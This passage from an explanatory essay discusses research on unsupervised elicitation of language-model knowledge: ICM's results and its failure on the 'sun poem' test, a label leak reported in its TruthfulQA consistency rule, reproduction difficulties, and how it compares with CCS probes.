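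Given two blog posts, ICM identified the one written by a man about 80% of the time, matching the accuracy of training on the correct labels. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, so ICM can do more than recover common human judgements.

The same paper reports a test that ICM failed. Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The prompt asked which poem was better without mentioning this preference. ICM, using Llama 70B, did no better than guessing.

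The failure to find the rule "prefer the poem with the sun" shows that coherence is not enough. It is not evidence that the search chose a rival feature over a truth the model represented, because the task was designed to be impossible. The rule is consistent, and a model could probably predict such labels from one another after seeing enough of them. But the search did not reach it, because nothing connected the sun with what the model associates with a good poem. "Salient" here refers to how readily the model associates a concept with the task, not to variance in the activations. Giving up probes removes the dependence on variance at a particular layer, but an unsupervised method still finds what the model already associates with the task.

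Later work also makes ICM's advantage over CCS less certain. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) reports that ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA relied on the true labels. The rule required two answers to have the same label if their true labels matched. If the model recognised one answer as obviously false, the rule could supply the right label for others the model was unsure about. This leak may have inflated ICM's 91% score on TruthfulQA.

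Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the original code and settings. On helpfulness, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Simpler techniques came close to the published results. For helpfulness and mathematics, nearly the same performance came from asking the model directly, removing contradictions from its answers and training it on the rest. These datasets were balanced and had no feature more salient than the right answer, so the results provide little evidence about harder cases, such as the political statements that misled bootstrapped prompting, a related method that needs less compute.

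Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe on the principle of mutual predictability, and it performed about as well as CCS. They explain that both methods favour a wide gap between two groups of activations. If the groups lie far apart, a classifier trained on some of the examples can confidently predict the labels of the rest, so mutual predictability is high whatever the division means. In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who had replicated ICM reported that, on everyday moral dilemmas, it separated restraint and self-care from assertiveness and duty. The researcher compared the result to principal component analysis because it seemed to capture a major source of variance.
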